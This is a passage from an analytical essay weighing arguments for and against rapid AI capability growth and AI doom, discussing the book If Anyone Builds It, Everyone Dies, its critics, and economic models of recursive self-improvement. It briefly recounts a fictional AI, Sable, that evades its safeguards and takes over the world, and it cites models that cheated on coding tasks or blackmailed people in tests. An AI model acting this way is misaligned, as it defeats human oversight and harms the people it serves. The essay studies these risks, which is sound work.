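To explain why the attempt should succeed, Yudkowsky and Soares point to the field's record in the book's online supplement, on a page called *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*. For decades computers struggled to tell pictures of cats from pictures of cars, until AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, far outperformed its rivals in 2012. Computers could not beat the best players at Go, which has many more possible moves than chess, until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.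 By 2020 GPT-3 could translate text and answer questions. In July 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares were writing, AI still struggled with long-term memory and consistent planning, for example when playing *Pokémon*. They expected researchers to overcome such obstacles too, since researchers are "pretty good at that" and there are many more of them than in 2012.

The authors do give an argument for growth, which is an induction from past successes. But a list of successes is a biased sample, because it leaves out any problem that researchers have not solved. The argument also has no time limit. If researchers always move on to the next obstacle, they may eventually succeed, but that could happen in 2030 or 2130. The authors acknowledge this uncertainty. They answer the question in the page's title with "It isn’t clear" and say that nobody knows whether any real obstacles remain.

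Some critics reply that today's AI only finds correlations in data, so its success at chess or writing text is no reason to expect it to make discoveries. That would be a direct rebuttal if it were right, but it is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

Collier has a subtler objection. She thinks the best reason to expect extraordinarily advanced AI is that fairly advanced AI already exists and keeps improving. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares, as she reads them, deny that studying existing systems can teach us anything about superintelligence. If so, they accept today's AI as evidence only when it helps them. One reader of the exchange that followed her review replied that the case for growth never rested on today's systems. On this view, human brains prove that general intelligence is possible, they have known limits that machines need not share, and progress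 is unlikely to stall permanently before AI goes well beyond them. That is a reasonable argument about the distant future, and Good could have made it in 1965. It gives much less support to a ban in the 2020s, for which the pace of recent progress is better evidence.

The authors' most useful statement about growth is on another page of the supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, where they write that their arguments don't require an AI that improves itself at unprecedented speed. The arguments require only that AIs keep getting better at "predicting and steering the world, until they surpass us". This is close to premises 1 and 2 of the doom argument, and the authors openly treat it as a requirement.

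They do think that sudden jumps are probable. Their model is a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron and runs away if it produces slightly more, although the physics is the same in both cases. Their evidence that intelligence has thresholds like this is that human brains resemble chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger, and only humans have been to the Moon. (The better-known comparison with gorillas is about power, not growth.)

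This is a single case, and the authors' own figures weaken it somewhat. To show how quickly AI models can triple in size, they note that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is more than six triplings in about four years. The models became much more useful, but no single tripling produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. Parameters may be a poor equivalent of brain size, and a threshold could still lie ahead, though the authors say nobody knows where.

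Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a date either. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* they compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first one would be ready in six years. They call timing a hard call. The "easy call", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is the conditional claim that people would lose control of a superhuman AI if they built one.

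### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

Collier's main criticism is that the book relies on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from subhuman to superhuman at most intellectual tasks, but gives the idea only two sentences in the introduction. She thinks the book's claim that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence depends on a fast takeoff. If progress is continuous, even if fairly quick, engineers can learn from their failures on weaker systems.

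Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, an AI that takes over the world, and Harms points out that Sable can't improve itself much until after it has won. The authors wrote it that way to show that an intelligence explosion isn't necessary. Harms also defends the claim that we get only one try, comparing superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. We have spacecraft and know a lot about flying them, but we would still have only one chance to deflect the asteroid. On this view, working with weak AI is useful but doesn't give us practice on an AI that could win.

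Harms also objects to treating "continuous" as if it meant "slow". The scenario *AI 2027*, which does argue for growth in detail, extends existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion.

In the comments, Collier agreed that her strongest wording about an intelligence explosion was inaccurate and withdrew it, but she still thought that the book needs a "radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. She pointed out that Sable changes overnight, during sixteen hours of thinking, and finds a way around its safeguards. Another commenter replied that the three technical advances behind Sable are the kind that separate one generation of real models from the next. More importantly, Collier wrote that without a discontinuity the book's case is "maybe plausible", but she couldn't see an argument that it is certain. Harms agreed that the book doesn't show that doom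 is certain.

The authors can argue that superintelligence would be very dangerous without assuming a jump in capability, but to show that everyone would die, they need either a jump or a very strong argument against learning from weaker systems. Harms thinks work on present-day AI is relevant but insufficient. The philosopher William MacAskill, who was disappointed by the book, has asked how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, given that future researchers will have better AI to help them. His doubts have little to do with growth, since he expects that fully automating AI research would bring three to five years' worth of progress in a single year.

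Kraus doesn't dispute growth either. The three questions in his title are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Only the second bears on the capability-growth claim, at premise 3. Kraus doubts that even a very intelligent machine would easily overcome good security, competing AIs and the slowness of laboratory work.

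Kraus sides with Collier on what will happen beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI you can safely test is in a different situation from the AI that could kill you, just as a test on Earth can't prove that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus accepts that this could happen but says they don't make clear why they expect such a sharp divide between the two situations. He also finds it implausible that the world around Sable is so passive. At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful AI regulations.

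### The charge that the argument can't fail

A harsher review came from the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute. The theory is about AI's motives rather than the growth of its capabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training with current methods gives AI alien preferences. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory about current methods should make testable predictions about current AI, but that this one seems to make them only about superintelligence.

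They then go through six pieces of evidence from the book's online supplement, including a model that cheated on coding tasks, one that blackmailed people in a test, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and so better evidence for human-like drives than for alien ones. They also object to the idea that an AI's friendliness is no evidence because the AI might be pretending. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

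The cookie example is good, but their own theory has a similar problem. People have done nearly everything, so almost any bad behaviour by a system trained on human writing will look human. To tell the two theories apart, someone would have to say in advance what an alien motive looks like and then search for it.

Readers who commented on the essay defended Yudkowsky and Soares by arguing that logic counts as well as data. One wrote that some dangers would not show up until systems were very capable, so a lack of examples today proves little. That point is correct, and a critic who accepted only observations of superintelligence would get every warning too late. But Barnett and colleagues explicitly don't ask for such observations. They ask for evidence about the premises, which even a valid argument needs. Logic can't settle whether training produces alien motives, because that is a factual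 question about neural networks.

Their remaining objection concerns growth more directly. They doubt that there will be a sharp line between a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and an "after", when any mistake is fatal. They imagine genetic engineers making people a little smarter in each generation. Eventually the enhanced people could defeat everyone else, but there would be many chances to notice and correct problems along the way. They place Microsoft between these extremes already, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI to enter this middle range too. So they accept that AI will become powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances, and their disagreement is about whether people can keep correcting it.

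Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy that slow growth wouldn't keep us safe. If you tried to enslave young dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly they grew up, because the adults would kill you anyway. Barnett and colleagues are right that there is no data on dragons, and the analogy shows only that slow growth isn't enough to make you safe. To justify near-certainty of doom, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that slow growth doesn't help at all.

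The broad version of the growth claim is nearly unfalsifiable. If AI made no progress for five years, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that researchers had met an obstacle of unknown size, a possibility their supplement allows. Only a very long stall, or a good theoretical reason to expect a ceiling, would count heavily against the claim. A version with dates, such as *AI 2027*, could be shown to be wrong much sooner. The broad claim may still be true, but the fact that it hasn't been refuted so far doesn't make it well tested.

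### Arguments that survive the loss of a premise

Kendiukhov defends the book by arguing that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" still holds even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments are wrong. In Kendiukhov's view, survival requires solving many different hard problems at once and under time pressure, so refuting an argument about one of them leaves the others to be solved.

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn criticises this way of arguing in *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges credits the essay with showing that having many arguments is no merit in itself, and summarises it as saying that people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is catchy than because any particular argument convinces them. The point about the number of arguments is better than the one about catchiness, which is an indirect argument.

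In an invented example, five independent safety problems each have a 50% chance of being solved in time, and people must solve all five to survive. The chance of survival is then 1 in 32, or about 3%. If a critic shows that one of the problems isn't real, the chance only rises to 1 in 16, which is why refuting arguments one at a time can feel futile. But this result depends on the problems being independent. If a single advance in understanding AI would solve all five, the chance of survival is 50%, and adding more problems that the same advance would solve doesn't lower it.

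Extra safety problems also can't make up for a failure of growth, because all five problems in the example arise only if someone builds a superintelligence. If the chance of superintelligence falls from 90% to 10%, the total risk falls from 87% to about 10%. A defender can therefore lose most of the arguments about alignment and still have a case, but needs the argument for growth.

Gyges also addresses self-acceleration directly. Early writing on AI risk imagined "a brain in a box in a basement" that improved itself explosively. Modern AI needs too much electricity and computing power for this to happen in a basement, so Gyges thinks anyone who feared that scenario should now fear doom less. This is fair, although Gyges admits future systems might be much more efficient. But it is a weak argument against growth in the large data centres where the leading companies train their models.

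### Which texts argue for growth

| Text or claim | Does it need growth? | How it treats growth |
|---|---|---|
| The title claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No | Leaves it open |
| The book's demand for a ban | Yes, and fairly soon | Argues for it briefly, from the field's record |
| The book's claim that humanity gets one try | Yes, with a gap between testable and dangerous AI | Supports the gap mainly with analogies |
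| *AI 2027* | Yes, and quickly | Argues for it in detail, with dates |
| Good's 1965 argument | Yes, up to the first ultraintelligent machine | Assumes that machine and argues from there |
| The "accumulative" path to catastrophe | Much less | Relies on the harms of weaker AI |

Short, informal arguments for doom most plainly assume growth. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post by someone who puts the risk at 2 to 20%, describes a common type that begins with "AGI will be powerful" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and then says that powerful systems can do unpredictable things. Arguments of this type open with the growth claim and give no support for it. The post also criticises long lists of reasons for doom, such as Yudkowsky's *A List of Lethalities*, for assuming a fast takeoff.

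Writers can also argue for growth without arguing for doom. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, co-written by MacAskill, argues that AI will greatly accelerate progress and recommends ways to prepare, such as spreading data centres across democratic countries and building AI tools that help people make decisions together.

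## What a direct rebuttal and a direct defence must each show

A critic can say that the capability-growth claim is false, or that nobody has given a good reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the philosopher John Pollock with naming these two kinds of objection. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the painter tells you the wall is white, you have a rebutting defeater. If you notice that the wall is lit by a red lamp, you have an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so, because red and white walls both look red in red light.

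Rebuttals and undercutting arguments can both be direct, because both can be about AI itself. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is a rebuttal. It argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that its builders would need to model. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) is an undercutting argument. It concludes that we lack sufficient reason to think that a superintelligence able to solve major human problems is close enough to justify taking substantial risks to build it. That conclusion could be true even if superintelligence is close. The paper is partly a reply to people who would accept worse climate change now in the hope that a superintelligence will fix it later. Undercutting is enough to answer them, because anyone who wants to take a risk needs a reason to expect the benefit, but it isn't enough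 to show that people have nothing to worry about.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi tries to reach that further conclusion with an undercutting argument. In a video clip quoted in the mathematician Olle Häggström's *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), she calls the claim that AI will probably become smarter than us by 2030 "completely baseless". She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a smarter machine, since anyone who could would already have built one. She infers that we should not be concerned. Häggström replies that the same reasoning would dismiss every technology that doesn't exist yet, and would have dismissed Szilard's 1939 warning about nuclear weapons.

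Häggström is right about the last step of Hattiangadi's argument. Her premise is also doubtful, since engineers train neural networks to do things that nobody knows how to write out as instructions. But a narrower version of her argument holds. Someone who says that AI will *probably* be smarter than us by 2030 needs evidence about that date, which a general story about self-improvement doesn't provide.

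### Four forms of direct rebuttal

A critic who wants to do more than undercut the case for capability growth needs to identify a mechanism that would keep AI from becoming dangerous, or delay it long enough to matter. The mechanism must also be testable.

| Form | Mechanism to name | Would support it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling below the dangerous level | What stops capability rising, however much money and computing power people add | Gains shrink towards zero on many kinds of task while spending grows and researchers try new methods | AI passes the proposed ceiling |
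| A bottleneck that makes the rise too slow to matter | The scarce input, and why AI can neither supply it nor do without it | Progress keeps pace with the scarce input even when the other inputs grow much faster | Progress speeds up while the input stays scarce |
| A gap between test scores and real ability | What raises scores without raising ability | Scores rise on published tests, but results on new tasks and in real work do not | Results on new tasks and in real work rise about as much as the scores |
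| A gap between ability and power | What an AI needs besides ability, and who can withhold it | Much more capable AI gains no more control over people and systems that resist it | AI takes such control despite active opposition |

A ceiling certainly exists somewhere, so the critic has to show that it is low. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several kinds. Even an optimal reasoner would not know everything. Even optimal algorithms and hardware would be limited by the resources of our solar system, which has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. The best possible neural network may fall far short of what another design could do with the same computing power. Progress may stall even earlier because of limitations in the AI that starts the process. An AI could overpower humanity long before it reached the limits of logic or of the solar system, so a critic has to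 show either that neural networks have a low limit or that progress will stall early.

A useful rebuttal names the nearest limit to capability growth. An expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Extrapolated far enough, the trend gives transistors smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, so it must end at some point. But the Planck length doesn't help predict when, because transistors would reach the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, long before.

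When one method reaches its limit, another may replace it. Alexander's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each replacing one that had reached its limit. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since ramjets reached their limit, because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. A critic who expects neural networks to level off therefore needs a reason to think that nobody will find a successor, or that nobody will pay for it.

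The argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* avoids this difficulty because it covers every method at once. Its opponents say that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. The authors answer that this argument establishes nothing. Even if they are right, they still need to show that nobody can build what nobody can model, and engineers routinely train networks without a mathematical model of the skill they want. They also need to show that a machine without general intelligence would be harmless, because on Sotala's account an AI need only lead in the few abilities that a takeover requires.

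Bottleneck arguments are mostly about speed, so a rebuttal that says capability growth will be "too slow to matter" must give a date. A delay from 2030 to 2045 would refute *AI 2027* but not the broad capability-growth claim.

In a comment on a chart of how much of its work Anthropic has automated, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a bottleneck argument that includes both a mechanism and a prediction. He argues that people can hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, which leaves humans with the work between tasks. That work is essential but hard to formalise. He predicts that even automating 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs won't cause a sudden jump. As a precedent, he cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users.

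Narayanan leaves out the weaknesses that his own research found in AI agents' creativity and judgement, because developers might soon overcome them. That makes his argument stronger, since it doesn't depend on those weaknesses lasting. But he would need to define a sudden jump numerically. Otherwise, if a company automated all its research tasks and its rate of progress doubled within a year, he and a defender could disagree about whether the prediction had failed.

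*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that difficulty with alignment could itself be a bottleneck. Developers can't make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system for automated research. The danger in premise 4 would then slow the growth in premise 1, at least among developers who noticed it.

Critics who say test scores overstate ability have to explain what raises the scores. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* suggests that models have become better at presenting language, which people mistake for better reasoning, and that companies use design tricks that encourage trust. Both could easily inflate a user's impression of a chatbot, but neither explains success at work that a computer checks, because how well a proof reads doesn't affect whether a program verifies it. Critics would need another explanation for such work, such as test questions leaking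 into the training data, though leaked questions can't explain success on a problem nobody had solved before.

The gap between ability and power is the only one of the four that lets a critic accept everything opponents say about intelligence. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* supposes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence exists, and describes checkpoints on any path from there to extinction. These are meant as red flags that show when the risk has become more pressing. This is a good way to state a rebuttal, because each checkpoint an AI passes counts against the rebuttal.

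Some critics use several forms together. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present AI as a "normal" technology like electricity. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes several theses it attributes to them, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Any one of these could be true without the others. Some forms conflict, though. For example, a critic who says that benchmarks measure nothing real can't also use flattening benchmark scores as evidence of a ceiling.

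### What a defender has to supply

A defender who wants to do more than point at a rising graph has four matching duties.

The defender needs a measure that tracks real ability, and should say in advance which results would discredit it. An average over many tasks may not be enough. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether AI's abilities are inherently uneven or only seem uneven when compared with people's. If they are inherently uneven, a rising average could hide a lasting weakness in something a takeover requires, such as carrying out a long plan against opponents who adapt.

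Growth also needs a lasting source. According to Alexander, forecasters who study the inputs think companies can keep scaling up AI at the current rate for another few years, mainly by building more data centres. Growth after that depends partly on whether AI research done by AI becomes the main source. A defender who relies on this has to show that it works, since building data centres is expected to sustain the current rate for only those few years.

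Few defenders state what level of capability would be dangerous. Unless they do, nobody can tell whether a proposed ceiling is above or below that level, and a defender can move the level whenever AI reaches it without disaster. "Superintelligence" is too vague, and *From AGI to ASI* treats it as an open question whether anyone can predict what a superintelligence will and won't be able to do. A list of specific abilities would be better, such as running a company for a year without human help or breaking into well-defended networks and keeping access to them.

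Finally, a defender has to give a reason to think that any ceiling lies above that level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no ceiling at human level, because computers have usually ended up far better and faster than people at tasks they can do at all. Within a year, Go AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This is decent evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Politics and war don't allow that kind of practice. The argument also shows only that a ceiling at human level is unlikely, and the dangerous level may be well above that of the best human.

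Defenders sometimes overstate how far capability would grow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that some people tacitly assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and so model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. Pinker's complaint about omniscience is fair against these people.

### Who has the burden of proof?

If an undercutting argument succeeds, you return to whatever you believed before you heard the evidence. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about what that prior belief should be.

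In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) calls one answer "default scepticism". On this view, crazy things rarely happen, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Many people in AI now predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, so they should have to produce a lot of evidence. Williams accepts that they have some, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic had found with Claude that week.

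*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues in reply that saying AI could be harmful is not extraordinary, and that optimists find the claim improbable because they picture a particular film plot. This is true of harm in general, but it doesn't answer Williams, because a transformation without historical precedent is extraordinary by definition.

A better reply is that "extraordinary" must be given a number to be usable, and that the number, as with Cegłowski's outside view, depends on what the claim is compared with. Freitas Groff (2023) tried to estimate one by collecting sets of past events that an AI takeover might plausibly belong to and looking at how often such things happened. He does not recommend his results as the final word, and they concern takeover or extinction rather than capability growth.

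The same difficulty arises in a dispute over *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, in which the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter objects that superintelligence might arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for any single one is very small. If it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 100 decades, each decade has a 1% chance and the next five years have 0.5%, half of Chappell's minimum. If the chance is spread over 1,000 decades, the five-year figure falls to 0.05%. We can't determine from the evidence which spread to use. Decades also differ, and one in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI should get a larger than average share of the chance.

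Alexander puts the burden of proof on the critics. He told Pinker that nobody has a compelling reason to expect the S-curve to flatten at any particular point. He therefore thinks anyone who claims AI will *never* reach some frightening level must either offer a model of the process or explain why a default rule, Lindy's Law, doesn't apply. Under Lindy's Law, if you know only how long a process has lasted, you should expect it to last about as long again. For example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago will probably erupt again soon, while one that last erupted 100,000 years ago probably won't.

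Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, seven years before he was writing. On the version of the rule he uses, the chance that the trend lasts at least *t* more years is

7 / (7 + *t*).

The chance that the trend ends within two years is therefore 2/9, or 22%, as he says. The same formula gives a 50% chance that it ends within seven years. If the dangerous level were ten years away at the current pace, the chance of reaching it before the trend changed would be 7/17, or about 41%. That is high enough to worry about, but far from the near-certainty of some doom arguments. A defender also can't calculate it without first stating a dangerous level. The formula counts any change in the trend as its end, including a speed-up. Its main assumption is that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life, which is doubtful because people argue most about a trend when it is most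 dramatic.

Häggström (2017) uses "vulgopopperian" to describe someone who puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the hypothesis they dislike and takes their own for granted until the other is conclusively proved. He aimed the term at critics of AI risk, but defenders can do the same.

Williams's rule and Alexander's are compatible because they apply to different claims. Williams asks for strong evidence from people who say that AI will transform the world within a few years, while Alexander asks for a reason from people who say that it will never become dangerous. Someone who says only that these things might happen, at an unknown date, satisfies both rules. But that person can't then dismiss the risk, as Williams recognises. He knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the other side could be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily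 on collective decisions.

### Direction, speed and scale

Williams divides the view he is examining into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. He sympathises with the sceptics, but his main conclusion is that their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than predicted. These are objections to the speed and scale of the predicted changes, not to their direction.

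This fits the bottleneck argument well, since Narayanan expects AI to take over more and more tasks, but it fits an impossibility argument less well. *Why machines will still not rule the world* says that development in this direction can never produce general intelligence. Williams excludes such arguments from the start, because he counts sceptics as "responsible" only if they don't assume that human abilities have mysterious mechanisms that machines could never replicate. His conclusion therefore depends partly on which sceptics he includes in the comparison.

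Defenders could also read too much into agreement about direction, which means only that AI will become more capable and do more of the work of AI research. Whether it will become capable enough to overpower humanity is a question about scale, where Williams thinks the sceptics have a case. An AI that is "less powerful" than its makers expect might be too weak for the doom argument or still powerful enough, and nobody can tell which from the direction alone.

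### From a slogan to a test

"Language models only predict text" is probably the best-known objection to the capability-growth claim. It describes how developers train a model without predicting what the model will be able to do. The description is also incomplete, because developers now follow text prediction with training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Newport makes a more definite claim in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". To test that claim, a reader needs to know what mechanism would prevent them, what observation would count against the claim, and by what date.

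The slogan fits best as a claim that one method has a ceiling. One possible mechanism is that language models learn from text in which people have already worked something out and from practice on tasks that a computer can grade. They should then keep improving where either source is plentiful and stall where both are scarce, as in choosing a research direction or running an organisation for months. This version is consistent with the mathematical proofs of 2026, since a computer can check a proof. That doesn't count in its favour, because anyone could have devised it after seeing the proofs, so it has to predict something new.

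Suppose that in January 2027 the two sides agree on 200 unpublished projects, each of which would take a skilled person about a month. A computer can grade half of them, and experts grade the other half without knowing whether a person or an AI did the work. The projects are chosen so that the best language models succeed at about 20% of each half. The critic predicts that by the end of 2029 the success rate will rise by at least 30 percentage points on the computer-graded projects and by less than 10 on the expert-graded ones. If the expert-graded rate rises by 10 points or more, the rebuttal fails. If both rates stay flat, something else is holding AI back, and the test is not evidence for or against this mechanism.

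The two sides should also say beforehand how surprising each result would be. Suppose the computer-graded rate rises as expected, and both sides agree that a flat expert-graded rate is 80% likely if AI is going to stop short of human level and 20% likely if it isn't. A flat result is then four times as likely if the critic is right. Someone who started with a 0.9 probability that AI will pass human level, as in the earlier worked example, would drop from odds of nine to one to nine to four, or about 69%. If the expert-graded rate rose instead, the same person would move up to 36 to one, or about 97%. One such test wouldn't settle the matter, but it would provide more useful evidence than another exchange of open letters.

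The critic would also have to connect the result to danger by arguing that overpowering humanity requires long projects that no computer can grade. That seems plausible, since an AI trying to take over would face opponents who adapt and would get few chances to practise.

Even if a critic showed that language models will stop improving, a defender could reply that the capability-growth claim covers any kind of AI. Another expert in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* says the biggest misconception is that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. The critic would still have to explain why a different method won't get past the point where language models stop.

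## Theory: would AI that does AI research keep speeding up?

Good's 1965 inference doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be than the last, or how long it would take to build. Chalmers tried to answer these questions with a philosophical argument in 2010, and economists now try to answer them with growth models. The models give conditions under which automated AI research would keep speeding up. Estimates of whether those conditions hold are mixed, and they depend on figures that AI companies mostly don't publish.

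*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and urged governments to act.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be human-level AI, that it will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster, a ban, or a lack of interest in building the next system.

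The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. But each gain might be smaller than the last. Fifty successive gains of 10% multiply intelligence by about 117. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the previous one, the total gain never reaches 22%.

Chalmers rules out shrinking gains with a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He defends it by saying that small differences in human design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, whose ability gave us the computer, while an average person's gives us nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because plenty of people about as clever as Turing designed nothing comparable. The thesis also leaves out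 how long each gain takes.

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the best-known philosophical reply. Thorstad argues that the claim of sustained acceleration is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, and gives four reasons to doubt it. Good ideas become harder to find. Research has bottlenecks, so speeding up one part helps only until another part limits progress. Physical resources are limited. Performance also tends to grow more slowly than the inputs behind it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in chess ratings.

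The standard evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This counts against a version of the proportionality thesis in which each gain is as easy as the last.

The chip figures can also be used against Thorstad. Chip density doubled roughly twenty times over that period while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold, which is only about 15% more researchers per doubling. Companies had to hire those researchers, because better chips couldn't do the research themselves. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty, and progress would have sped up. Automated AI research would create this kind of loop, since better AI would add to the supply of research. A critic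 therefore has to show that the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the supply of research, or that one of Thorstad's other limits applies first.

### A model with two outcomes

Economists make this comparison with an equation based on one that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort (by people or machines), and k is a constant. If developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

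Whether research keeps speeding up depends largely on the exponents λ and β. λ is the effect of adding more research effort at the same time, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises.

With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows for any β above zero. If AI does the research instead, and R rises in proportion to A, then doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research. The growth rate becomes k · A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

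| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 times as long | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4, 5.2 | 4.7 years |
| 0 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 1.23 times as long | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4, 27.6 | 30 years |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times never add up to more than about 5.3 times the first one, so the model reaches infinity after 64 months. No real technology can do this. The thirteenth doubling would take less than a month and the thirtieth less than a day, yet people or AI would still have to train and test each new system before it could help build the next.

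*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes this point mathematically. A true runaway, in which growth becomes infinite, requires the time each loop takes to fall rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential for as long as the conditions hold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay in its model as the time between an improvement in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity. Progress can still accelerate when this delay is long, but people have more time to notice.

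Even in the slowing case, software doubles in efficiency ten times in 30 years, making it about a thousand times more efficient with no increase in computing power. A λ − β of −0.3 is therefore a little reassuring about the next five years, but not about the much longer period Chalmers is willing to wait.

Both cases assume that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. At present it doesn't, because people and experiments still supply much of the effort. So there are two numbers to estimate. The first is the return to research, λ/β, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. The second is how many times effort doubles each time efficiency doubles. Their product is the strength of the loop, and progress keeps accelerating without outside help if it is above 1.

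### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength from published data. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. They reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity.

They put the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and the main inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

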